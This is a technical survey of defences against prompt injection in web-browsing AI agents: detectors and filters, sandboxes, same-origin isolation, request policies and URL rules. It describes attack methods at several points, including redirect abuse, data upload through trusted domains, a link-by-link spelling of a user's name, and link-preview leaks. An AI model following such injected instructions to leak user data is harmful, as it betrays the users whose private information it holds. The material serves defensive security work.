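The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. At its normal setting, it wrongly flagged no harmless results in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. Liu searched the detector's public training sources and found none of the test attacks, but the detector had trained on similar agent data. False-alarm rates were more consistent than catch rates across AgentDojo and τ-bench, so a developer can learn a lot by running a detector on the agent's own harmless data. The catch rates are probably too high, because all the attacks were fixed in advance and Liu set the thresholds on the test data.

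### Tests on injections from live websites

*BrowseSafe++* adds real attacks to the invented ones in the original BrowseSafe benchmark. Of its 38,675 pairs of pages, 6,488 keep injections from BrowseSafe, and 32,187 use injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection unchanged and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one lacks the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout.

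Among general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra had the best F1, about 0.91 to 0.92, but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but missed more attacks. The researchers also trained two small detectors of 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. The text detector reached an F1 of 0.983 on HTML with a false-alarm rate of 1.35%. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models. Training on pages from the same benchmark helped here too. The detector's false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simple text format.

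The collection method also limits what these results can show. An injection from a live website entered the benchmark only if the existing classifier or a keyword search flagged it and the three models' votes then confirmed it as an attack. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a detector can find live attacks that these methods miss.

A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. In one study, 15 models classified pages and, separately, carried out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model. However, some models also flagged more than half of the harmless pages, so the 74% partly reflects indiscriminate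 flagging.

### Removing the injection and keeping the page

A filter can delete the hostile note from a page of hotel reviews and leave the honest reviews for the planner. The filter still has to detect which words are hostile, but deleting harmless text by mistake loses less information than blocking the whole page.

DataFilter is a separate model that removes injected instructions from data. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 19,000 ordinary examples of requests with accompanying data. They planted instructions at the start, middle or end of the data and trained the model to return the data without them. They also included untouched examples so that the filter would learn to leave clean text alone. Early versions sometimes invented an ending after deleting an injection, so the team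 added texts that stop abruptly and trained the filter to stop there too.

The filter processes the user's request along with the page, which helps it identify which instructions belong on the page. In a test without the request, the filter stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless items on a to-do list.

With the request included, and GPT-4o as the planner, the results on AgentDojo were:

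| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Highest success rate of four fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 71.1% | 35.7% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% |

The detectors stopped harmless tasks and let many attacks through. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter would add about 4% to both the cost and the running time of tasks with GPT-5.1. With the faster GPT-4o, it would add 1% to the cost but 17.5% to the time. The filter works poorly with very long user prompts, so developers may have to give it a shortened version of the request.

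DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system that combines three defences, has a similar component called the injection isolator. A language model reads each tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request. An ordinary program then removes those passages before the result enters the agent's memory. The isolator's model only chooses what to cut, whereas DataFilter's model writes out the whole cleaned text and could change the harmless parts by mistake.

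The other two parts of DRIFT plan the agent's tool calls in advance and check any departure from the plan. They can't stop an instruction to recommend a certain hotel, because the agent can obey it without making an unusual tool call. The isolator can remove that instruction, and it also keeps hostile text from staying in memory and influencing later steps. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the isolator alone lowered attack success from 30.7% to 9.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.6% to 61.5%. With all three parts, attack success was 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell to 57.3%.

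Both filters depend on recognising a conflict with the user's request, which is hard when the user has asked the agent to follow an installation guide. Wang and colleagues saw this weakness in attacks that got past DataFilter, some of which were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can try something else after a failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against automated and human attackers who adapted to them. The attackers defeated all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found rates near zero. The defences included spotlighting, Meta-SecAlign and several detectors, and combining detectors didn't solve the problem.

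The tests gave attackers a lot of help: Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing budgets, and their automated attack on the detectors received each detector's score after every attempt. Someone who leaves a comment on a hotel page usually gets no such feedback. But attackers can practise on a detector that anyone can download, and they can study a widely used browser as a fixed target. The results show that a detector can't be relied on to stop a determined attacker, but they don't show how often a less capable attacker would succeed.

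Later tests have mostly had similar results. One of Nasr's co-authors ran the team's automated search against DataFilter, and the attacks succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% against the undefended agent. Simpler, hand-written attacks designed to fool DataFilter had succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a defence can pass one adaptive test and fail a stronger one. Attacks aimed at DRIFT's isolator raised the success rate only from 1.4% to about 2%, but this result is hard to interpret because the attacks were weaker than Nasr's and DRIFT's other two defences were also running.

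*BrowseSafe++* includes adaptive tests of seven agents. An automated attacker began with an injection from a real or synthetic page and could revise it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all. The original injections achieved their goals in 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. After revision, the rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five agents. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer worked much more often than those that had to change something in an application (41% versus 8% against Sonnet 5, for example). Many current injections seem to fail because nobody has refined them, so their low success rate is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do.

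### Is filtering worth the trouble?

OpenAI makes a more basic objection, arguing that a well-developed injection looks like an ordinary message, so recognising it is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is a 2025 email that posed as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and asked an assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user prompt asked the assistant to research the day's emails. To judge such an email, a detector might need to know whether the meeting it mentions took place and whether the company uses that address.

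The same words can be legitimate on one page and hostile on another, as with the installation guide and the hotel's confirmation code. Giving the detector more context helps only somewhat. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result. The models caught 54% to 78% of injections in the agent tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best specialised detectors caught. Giving the request to one small detector, Sheltron, raised its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%, although its makers hadn't documented that use. A detector also couldn't tell from the user's request whether the meeting in the email had happened.

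OpenAI limits what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie.

This is a strong argument against relying on a detector alone, but a detector can still be useful as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attacks. Most injections found on public websites are unsophisticated. A detector can also reduce harm that limits on tools can't prevent, such as a biased hotel recommendation.

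A detector's added protection depends on which attacks would succeed without it. If nearly all crude injections already fail against the planner, a detector that catches 99% of them prevents little harm, while its false alarms still interrupt people. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates would be misleading, because an injection that gets past one is often disguised well enough to get past the other. A fairer test would compare the same agent with and without the detector, against attackers who adapt to each setup, and count the harmless tasks the detector stops.

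## Running the fetch in a sandbox

A detector will miss some hostile pages, so developers also limit what an agent can do after reading one. One way is execution isolation, which means running the fetch in a sandbox. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a sandbox as a boundary on what the agent can read, write and modify. For a web fetch, that means restricting the code that runs, the accounts the browser is logged in to and the networks it can reach.

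Execution isolation does not keep the page's text away from the planner. If the agent opens the hotel page in an isolated browser on a remote machine, the reviews still enter the context, and the planner can still follow the hostile note and do anything the sandbox permits. Some systems isolate the text instead. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for browser agents, keeps everything an attacker controls out of the context until the agent asks to see it. A planner can't obey reviews it never sees, but a sandbox is still useful for containing code on the page that could attack the browser.

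### What each layer stops

A sandbox can combine several layers. The table applies five of them to the hotel search.

| Layer | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable container or remote browser | Code on a hostile page infects the user's computer | The agent sends the guest's details out from inside the container |
| Separate browser profile | The agent opens the inbox in the user's everyday browser | The agent misuses an account the user has logged in to in its own profile |
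| Logged-out browsing | The agent misuses any of the user's web accounts | The agent leaks the name, email address and travel dates in its context |
| No access to local files | The agent uploads a passport scan from the user's disk | The agent leaks a scan the user attached to the request |
| Blocked private addresses | The agent reads an internal company site | The agent sends data to the attacker's public server |

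Like limits on tools, these layers don't prevent a bad recommendation.

A container gives a program its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the host. Its system instead gives each job its own small virtual machine, which isolates the job more strongly and still starts quickly. A remote browser adds more isolation by running the page on somebody else's computer.

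Deleting the environment after each task also removes anything a hostile page left behind. However, products often keep the logins, which matter most to an attacker. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works in a virtual browser and pauses when a site needs a login, so that the user can take over and enter the password without the agent capturing screenshots. The cookies that keep the user logged in then persist across sessions. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes a similar feature, where a new session can load a saved profile and start already logged in. This saves the user effort, but a hostile review the agent reads next week could exploit a login from today.

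*Tracekit Box* keeps credentials outside the virtual machine, which holds only placeholders. A proxy on the host inserts the real credentials into requests to specified sites and removes them from the responses. A hijacked agent therefore can't easily steal the credentials, but it can still use the accounts.

Brave's AI browsing mode creates a separate browser profile that shares no cookies, logins or stored site data with the user's regular profile. This separation would have blocked an important step in the attack on Comet, in which the assistant read a login code in the user's open Gmail account. In a new profile, the assistant would have found only Gmail's login page. But the profile remains after the user closes the window, so any logins the user adds can build up in it. Brave warns that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

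ChatGPT Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since retired, had a logged-out mode in which the agent did not use the user's existing cookies. According to OpenAI, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or access the computer's file system, whether logged in or out. These restrictions suit the hotel search because anyone can read hotel prices and reviews without an account or access to the user's files.

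### Private network addresses

An agent often runs somewhere an outsider can't reach, such as inside a company's network. If instructions on a hostile page cause it to fetch an internal address, the agent can bring back pages that the attacker couldn't open directly. Security people call this server-side request forgery. A common target is the metadata service, which a cloud server can often reach at a private address to get temporary credentials.

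Docker's *Fetch Tool* documentation describes a page fetcher that by default blocks connections to the machine it runs on, private network ranges and the metadata service. The fetcher checks the address when it connects, after looking up the site's name. The timing is important because an attacker can register an ordinary public name and point it at a private address, which would get past a check on the name alone.

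The tool also has lists of allowed and blocked sites, but it checks only the text of the address, so a request can reach a blocked IP address written in a different notation. The default block does not cover requests that go through Docker Desktop's proxy, although Docker limits these to its own domains when the block is on. Developers can turn the block off if their agents need an internal service, but Docker strongly recommends that they then list the few hosts the agent may reach.

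Docker describes the tool as read-only because it can fetch pages but not submit forms. It can still leak data through the web addresses it requests. Blocking private addresses doesn't prevent leaks to a public server, so developers also need rules on public addresses.

### How an agent undoes the browser's own isolation

Browsers have used the same-origin policy to separate websites since 1995. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme, host and port, and a script from one origin cannot read data belonging to another. All three parts must match exactly. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the http and https versions of a page count as different origins, as do the same site with and without "www". The policy doesn't restrict people, who can copy text from one tab and paste it into another.

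Site isolation backs up this rule by running different websites in separate operating-system processes. If a hostile page exploits a browser flaw and takes over its own process, it still can't directly read other sites' data, which is in other processes.

Neither protection was designed for an agent that reads several sites. Suppose the agent opens the user's inbox to check the travel dates and then reads the hotel page, so that both texts are in its context. If the hotel page contains an instruction to share the contents of the inbox, the agent can type them into a form there. Neither protection blocks this, because no script has read another origin's data and no process has accessed another's memory. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate trust zone and the agent's conversation history as another. The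 agent connects these zones as part of its normal work.

The software around the model can also give attackers a way in. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., 2026) examines two agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. All nine run the agent in a separate process from the web pages and use channels to pass messages between them. An attacker who had already taken over a page's process could use these channels to send the agent instructions that appear to come from the user. A model trained to distrust web pages would not recognise that these instructions came from one. Unlike an ordinary injection, this attack requires a serious browser flaw.

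### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how well seven agentic browsers keep content from different sites separate. In January and February 2026, they built small web pages about a fictional Alice, each naming different animals she liked. One page said she liked cats and embedded a page from another site that said she liked horses. If an agent on the outer page answered that Alice liked horses, it must have read the embedded page. They ran similar tests with several open tabs, hidden text, passwords and chat history. When an agent didn't do what they asked, they repeated the attempt at least three times in new chats.

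| Browser | Read a page embedded from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
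| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

An agent that can both read another site and type into a page is dangerous because an attacker can receive what it has read. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude and Comet could all do both. Copilot read other sites' tabs without asking but apparently couldn't type into a page. Memory can also get around a restriction on reading tabs. Comet did not read another site's open tab, but when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it about Alice near the end of the study, it listed animals from pages it had visited earlier.

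The researchers demonstrated a complete theft only on Atlas. Their test page contained a simplified injection and an embedded page from another site. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the embedded content and typed the summary into a form, which sent it to the test page's owner. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This is more worrying because an embedded advertisement could steal from the page a user is reading, whereas sites with private data usually prevent other sites from embedding them. For the other three browsers, the researchers showed that an attack could work if an injection succeeded, but they had no working injection. Their simple test, in which the user told the agent to do whatever the page said, succeeded only on Atlas.

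Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox had not responded when the University of Washington described the study after its presentation in April.

OpenAI's objection is partly right, because the study shows what agents can access, not how often an attacker would succeed. Wang and colleagues have since measured this. In their tests, a user first asked the agent to handle private data on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then gave it an ordinary task on another site where an attacker had planted instructions. They ran each of 50 pairings of site types three times on Atlas. Their results add up to 99 of 150 runs in which the agent wrote the private data into the second site. The pages were synthetic, and real users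 may seldom handle private data just before meeting an attack, but real attackers might also do better than these injections, which were hand-written and not refined after failures.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page with another site embedded in it and write the summary on the same page. BrowserOS copied the embedded site's data into the page every time. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the sites one after the other and nobody had planted an injection.

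SOPGuard restores a version of the same-origin policy. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and asks the model which earlier items went into each new piece of text. If the agent tries to type text into a page from a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In its developers' tests, SOPGuard eliminated violations of the policy and added 2% to 6% to the running time, without significantly affecting how many tasks the agent completed.

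These results depend on correct labels, but the model that assigns the labels also reads the hostile pages. The check runs when the agent writes text into a page, so it might not catch data hidden in a web address the agent requests. It also relies on the user's attention. Copying a confirmation code from an inbox to a hotel site is a legitimate transfer between origins, and a user who has approved many such transfers may approve a theft as well. Brave avoids asking permission for each site because, in its experience, repeated prompts train people to ignore warnings.

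### ceLLMate: rules on what the browser may request

A sandbox can also restrict individual actions on a site. Such rules are difficult to write for clicks, because clicking the same spot on the screen might open a review on one page and cancel a booking on another. Blocking particular tools doesn't work well either. When researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the link.

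Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, place the rules on HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. However the agent reaches the checkout button, the browser has to send the same kind of request to place the order. Their system has two parts that a site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write in advance:

- An *agent sitemap* gives requests meaningful names. An entry for a shop might match requests that submit data to the checkout address, name them "PlaceOrder" and specify where to find the order's total.
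- *Policies* allow or deny the named actions, or allow them on a condition, such as a total of no more than 50 dollars. A policy can also limit the number of requests, since a 50-dollar limit alone would permit two orders of 49 dollars.

When the user gives the agent a task, a language model predicts which sites the task requires and picks the smallest set of policies that would allow the agent to finish. It also fills in values such as a price limit. This model receives only the user's request and the policies, so a hostile page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension enforces it until the user changes it. However, the request has to name the site, so the system would refuse to search for the best hotel in a city until the user had named a booking site.

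Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Three models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of the tasks in each category. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed values such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. A missing policy stalls the task, while an unnecessary one gives a hijacked agent more freedom.

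To test the protection in the worst case, the ceLLMate paper replaced the agent with scripts that carried out an attacker's goals directly. The 12 goals came from WASP, the set of web-navigation tasks also used to test Meta-SecAlign, and included deleting projects and stealing access tokens on GitLab, a site for software development. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote, so the active policies allowed none of these actions, and ceLLMate blocked all 12.

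This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but not that ceLLMate would stop 100% of attacks, because every goal tested required a forbidden action. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks, which make the agent post a harmful comment, because the agent is allowed to post comments there. ceLLMate does not check what a comment contains or whether a hostile page prompted it. The researchers also did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with the policies in force.

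ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with it and a 100-entry sitemap, and 16.0 seconds with a 300-entry sitemap, an increase of 7% to 15%. Meng and colleagues expect an agent's thinking time to hide most of this delay.

The bigger drawback is the work of writing sitemaps. The GitLab sitemap was written by hand for 51 functions, and every participating site would need its own and would have to update it as the site changed. If a sitemap omits an action, the extension adds no protection for that action. The extension also doesn't check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

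### Sandboxing an agent that has to be logged in

A sandboxed agent is reasonably safe if it is logged out and only reads hotel prices, although a malicious page could still get it to reveal details from its context or give bad advice. The sandbox offers less protection if the user asks the agent to move an existing booking to a cheaper room, because the agent must then act in the user's account on the hotel site, which is outside the sandbox.

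The container still protects the user's computer, and the block on private addresses still protects the internal network, but the agent can no longer browse logged out. A separate profile starts empty, but the user has to log in to the hotel site inside it, which puts the account in the same sandbox as the hostile review. The review could then tell the agent to cancel the booking or copy the home address from the account page. Keeping the password outside the sandbox, as *Tracekit Box* does with credentials, would not prevent this, because the site accepts the agent's requests as the user's own.

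The same-origin policy doesn't help either if the review and the account page share an origin. ceLLMate could allow the agent to change a booking but not to cancel it or contact unrelated sites. It would still permit a change to the wrong room unless somebody had written a condition against it. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, Atlas's agent paused to make sure the user was watching. This helps only if the user notices the mistake in time.

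The user can still limit the damage. If the hotel emails a confirmation code, the user can read it and type it in, so the agent never needs access to the inbox. The user can also create a new profile with only the hotel login and delete it after the task, which prevents later pages from exploiting that login. A successful attack could then reach only the hotel account, and only during that task. That may be acceptable if the site allows free cancellation, but much less so if the account stores a payment card and the agent can make non-refundable bookings with it.

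## Limiting the addresses an agent may fetch

Whenever an agent requests a page, it sends information to the site's server, which can record the address. If hostile text has told the agent to add a guest's name to the address, the server can record that too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that such requests can happen in the background, where the user may never notice them. An app can also send a request without the agent using its fetch tool, for example by loading an image in the agent's answer.

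Software outside the model can refuse to request certain addresses. The refusal doesn't depend on the model or a detector recognising an injection, so it still works after hostile text has misled the agent. However, it is hard to find a rule that stops leaks and still lets the agent browse.

### Reputable sites and safe addresses

A site's reputation does not determine whether an exact address on it is safe to request. Requesting the home page of a small hotel's little-known website reveals very little, because every visitor uses the same address. A famous site can be less safe if it redirects visitors to other sites or lets strangers open accounts and collect data there.

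Developers can restrict an agent to listed sites with a domain allowlist or bar it from listed sites with a domain blocklist. Both apply to whole sites. An exact-address rule instead checks the complete address, usually by testing whether that address existed before the agent requested it.

| Request | Allowlist | Blocklist | Exact-address rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page of an unlisted family hotel | Refuses | Permits | Permits if the address is already known |
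| New address containing the guest's name, on the attacker's server | Refuses | Permits unless someone has listed the server | Refuses |
| New address containing the guest's name, on a listed site that forwards it to the attacker | Permits unless the software also checks the destination | Refuses | Refuses |
| Well-known page with a hostile review | Permits if someone has listed the site | Permits unless someone has listed the site | Permits |

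A blocklist gives little protection against theft, because an attacker can register a new domain. It is more useful for keeping an agent away from particular sites, such as ones a company has already found to be malicious.

The way the software matches domains can also affect which addresses an agent may fetch. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Server tools*, an entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com. This is convenient, but risky if the domain belongs to a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain. Anthropic's web fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. A developer who tries to block example.com/forum blocks nothing, and one who wants to allow a single hotel's page on a booking site has to allow the whole site.

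### How an allowed domain can leak

Many legitimate sites have redirects, addresses that send the visitor on to another site. If the software checks only the first domain, an attacker can use a redirect on an allowed site to send the agent's request to their own server. Tenable (2025) used this weakness to get past an earlier OpenAI check. Bing's search results linked to other sites through bing.com addresses, which the check accepted because of their domain. An AI company's own site can have redirects too. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes a chain of three flaws, including a redirect on claude.com.

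The remedy is to check every address in a chain of redirects. Anthropic has done this since October 20, 2026 in Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. An address reached through a redirect must pass both the organisation's domain list and the agent's own (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

Checking redirects doesn't help if the data's final destination is on an allowed site. mbgsec's *Claude Pirate* (2025) comments on an attack, first published in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, that had Claude upload a user's data through Anthropic's file service, where the attacker could retrieve it. The attack worked because Claude trusted api.anthropic.com, where anyone can register an account. Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, caused a similar problem for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb,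 lists a June 2026 fix that removed Hugging Face from the domains the agent was preapproved to visit.

An allowlist has to leave out any site through which an outsider could receive data, even if its owner is reputable. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, calls this kind of allowlist a much stronger protection than Anthropic's default rule, but warns that choosing the domains is tricky.

Fake domain names can also use lookalike characters. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a", so a fake amazon.com can look identical to the real one. Software that compares the characters exactly can distinguish them, but an administrator may copy the fake name into an allowlist, or a user may approve it in a warning. Programs may also convert such characters differently, so that one checks one domain and another fetches a different one. In its spring 2026 documentation, Anthropic advised developers to use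 only basic Latin characters in domain names where possible, and to check their lists regularly for unusual characters.

Even a carefully chosen allowlist can be too strict for ordinary browsing. Someone looking for a hotel may want to compare dozens of small sites that no developer would think to list. Asking the user about each one isn't a good solution, because people may learn to ignore frequent warnings, a concern OpenAI and Brave share. An allowlist works better for a narrow job, such as answering questions from one company's documentation.

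### OpenAI's index of public addresses

In January 2026 OpenAI described an exact-address rule meant to avoid both problems. It belongs to a safeguard called Safe Url and works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's records.
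3. If it finds a match, it loads the page or image without asking the user.
4. If it finds no match, it either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address, explains that the link may share information from the conversation, and lets the user copy or open it.

The crawler has no access to the conversation, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The hotel's public page loads normally, but the same address with the guest's name added fails the check because the crawler hasn't recorded it. Likewise, if an attacker puts a new destination containing the guest's name inside a trusted site's redirect address, the combined address won't match a recorded one.

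The rule can also stop legitimate requests. Booking sites often put the dates and number of guests into the address of a results page, and a crawler is unlikely to have recorded every combination. A missing match doesn't show whether the agent is sending the dates to get a price or to leak them. OpenAI's post doesn't say how often agents need addresses that aren't in the index.

In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger writes that he reported the leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but he found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. He considers the new rule a significant improvement, but worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about it or may forget to apply it. As he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the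 user types, for the rest of that chat. This exception lets people open pages that the crawler has missed, at little risk as long as the user knows where the address came from.

### Anthropic's rule against composed addresses

Anthropic took a different approach when it released its web fetch tool for developers in September 2025. The tool accepts an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, in one of these places:

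- a message from the user;
- a result from a tool that the developer runs;
- a result from an earlier web search or web fetch.

Claude can't fetch an address it has composed itself. If hostile text tells it to add the guest's name to the attacker's address, the software blocks the request because that exact address hasn't appeared before. Willison considered this ban the most protective part of the rule, since common attacks have the model build an address from private data.

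Unlike OpenAI's rule, this one needs no index of the web, and it allows a new page if the user pastes in the address. But it also allows addresses supplied by pages the agent has read, including hostile pages. Under OpenAI's rule, an attacker would first have to get a crawler to record those addresses.

The software also has to distinguish the user's own text from text that came from elsewhere. Willison points out that many developers put emails or documents into the user's message along with the request. The tool then treats any address in an attacker's email as if the user had provided it. This is less serious than letting the agent compose addresses, because the attacker must write the addresses before knowing the private data. However, the attacker can still supply many addresses and get the agent to choose among them.

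### Spelling a name with links

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could learn private information from the links an agent chose to follow. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack, which targeted Claude's chat app. The app can remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. Paul built a website with links for the letters of the alphabet and gave Claude a pretext for choosing the link that matched the next letter of the user's name. Each choice led to a page with another set of links, and the server recorded the sequence. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it in an ordinary browser would have seen something else.

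Claude fetched only addresses that the site had supplied, but Paul still obtained the user's name, home city and employer. According to dyb, the user had never told Claude the city, and Claude had inferred it from the name of a school programming event.

An agent can leak information through its choice of links. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of n equally likely links conveys log₂ n bits, or about 4.7 bits for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Paul's pages also had a link for the hyphen, which raised the figure to 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the attack needed about 30 requests, which could carry up to 143 bits in total.

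| Links to choose from | 1 request | 10 requests | 30 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| 27 | 4.75 bits | 48 bits | 143 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 100 bits | 299 bits |

These are upper limits. Letters in a real name are partly predictable, so a name contains less information than a random string of the same length.

The ban on composed addresses still made theft much slower. If an agent could write its own addresses, one request could carry about 950 bits in 200 letters and hyphens. When the agent can only follow links, an attacker needs a separate request for each letter, which gives monitoring software time to react. dyb suggests watching for a quick series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. He admits that ordinary documentation with numbered pages could cause false alarms. An attacker could also easily avoid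 detection by using addresses of equal length.

Developers can also limit the number of fetches. With 27 links per page, ten fetches can spell at most ten letters. A limit protects long documents well but small facts poorly, because a single choice between two links can reveal whether the user works for a particular company.

OpenAI had dealt with a similar attack a few months earlier. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the security company Radware got data out of ChatGPT using a set of addresses that each ended in a different letter or digit. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the links appeared in a public index or came from the user.

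A public index makes this kind of attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Rehberger notes that a site with 36 indexed pages could use one for each letter and digit, a problem he says OpenAI also acknowledges in its paper. A larger site could assign whole words to thousands of pages. He suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or refusing to fetch the same address twice in a session, so that an attacker couldn't keep reusing the page for a common letter. Both measures would slow the leak, but a large site could have several pages for each letter.

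### The fix and what it gave up

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and didn't pay him a reward. It then stopped web fetch from following links in the pages it had fetched. According to Willison, this fixed the problem because an attacker's page could no longer provide the next set of letters.

The fix also made the tool worse at browsing. dyb notes that an agent without link-following can't move through a site's numbered pages or between linked pages of documentation. In the hotel search, the agent could open a hotel's page from the search results but couldn't click through to the second page of reviews. It would have to find that page with another search or ask the user for the address.

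dyb proposes a compromise in which the user names the sites whose links the agent may follow during that conversation. This would suit the hotel search fairly well. If the user named only the booking site, a hostile review could still steer the agent around that site, but the reviewer normally couldn't see which pages it had requested. The user would have to choose the sites carefully, though, since naming the attacker's site would reopen the leak.

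The fix apparently covers Claude's chat app but not the tools Anthropic sells to developers. In its August 2026 version, Anthropic's developer documentation page *web fetch tool* still listed earlier fetch results as an accepted source of addresses. It warned developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. The November version, published in Chinese as *網頁擷取工具*, still accepts addresses from earlier fetch results by default. Managed Agents adopted a similar rule on October 7, according to the release notes. The two products' defaults differ mainly in how they treat the output of other tools.

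| Only place the address has appeared | Developer's own use of web fetch | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| User's typed message | Accepts | Accepts |
| Web search result | Accepts | Accepts |
| Page fetched earlier | Accepts | Accepts |
| Output of a command the agent ran | Accepts if the developer's software ran it | Refuses |
| Claude's own output | Refuses | Refuses |

The difference in the fourth row can undo the ban on composed addresses. A command can print whatever text Claude gives it, including a new address that contains private data. Once that address comes back as a tool result, web fetch treats it as one that has already appeared. Anthropic warns developers about this and lets them exclude any tool whose output may repeat Claude's text.

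The same setting lets developers apply the July fix themselves, by accepting addresses from search results but not from fetched pages. This is sensible for an agent that holds private data, but probably unnecessary for one that has no information about its user. Choosing a default is harder for Anthropic because it can't know what data each developer will put in the context.

The current tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters and any that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the key was in the developer's instructions or the text of a user's message. The second check protects some of the most damaging secrets, but it wouldn't have stopped Paul's attack, because names and cities don't look like passwords.

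### Requests that the rules don't cover

A rule on the fetch tool applies only to requests that tool makes. Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram often preview links in messages, and they request the linked pages themselves. PromptArmor warned in February 2026 that this could leak data from agents that people talk to through such apps. Hostile text gets the agent to include a link containing private data in its reply, and the app requests that address as soon as the message arrives. Without previews, the user would normally have to click the link for the data to leak. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent, had this weakness by default when used through Telegram.

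To prevent this, the developer has to turn off previews or check the links in the agent's replies before the app displays them. Images in replies also have to be blocked or checked. According to Rehberger, Microsoft dealt with the image leak in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing the page from loading outside images. A general ban is crude, but nobody has to judge individual addresses.

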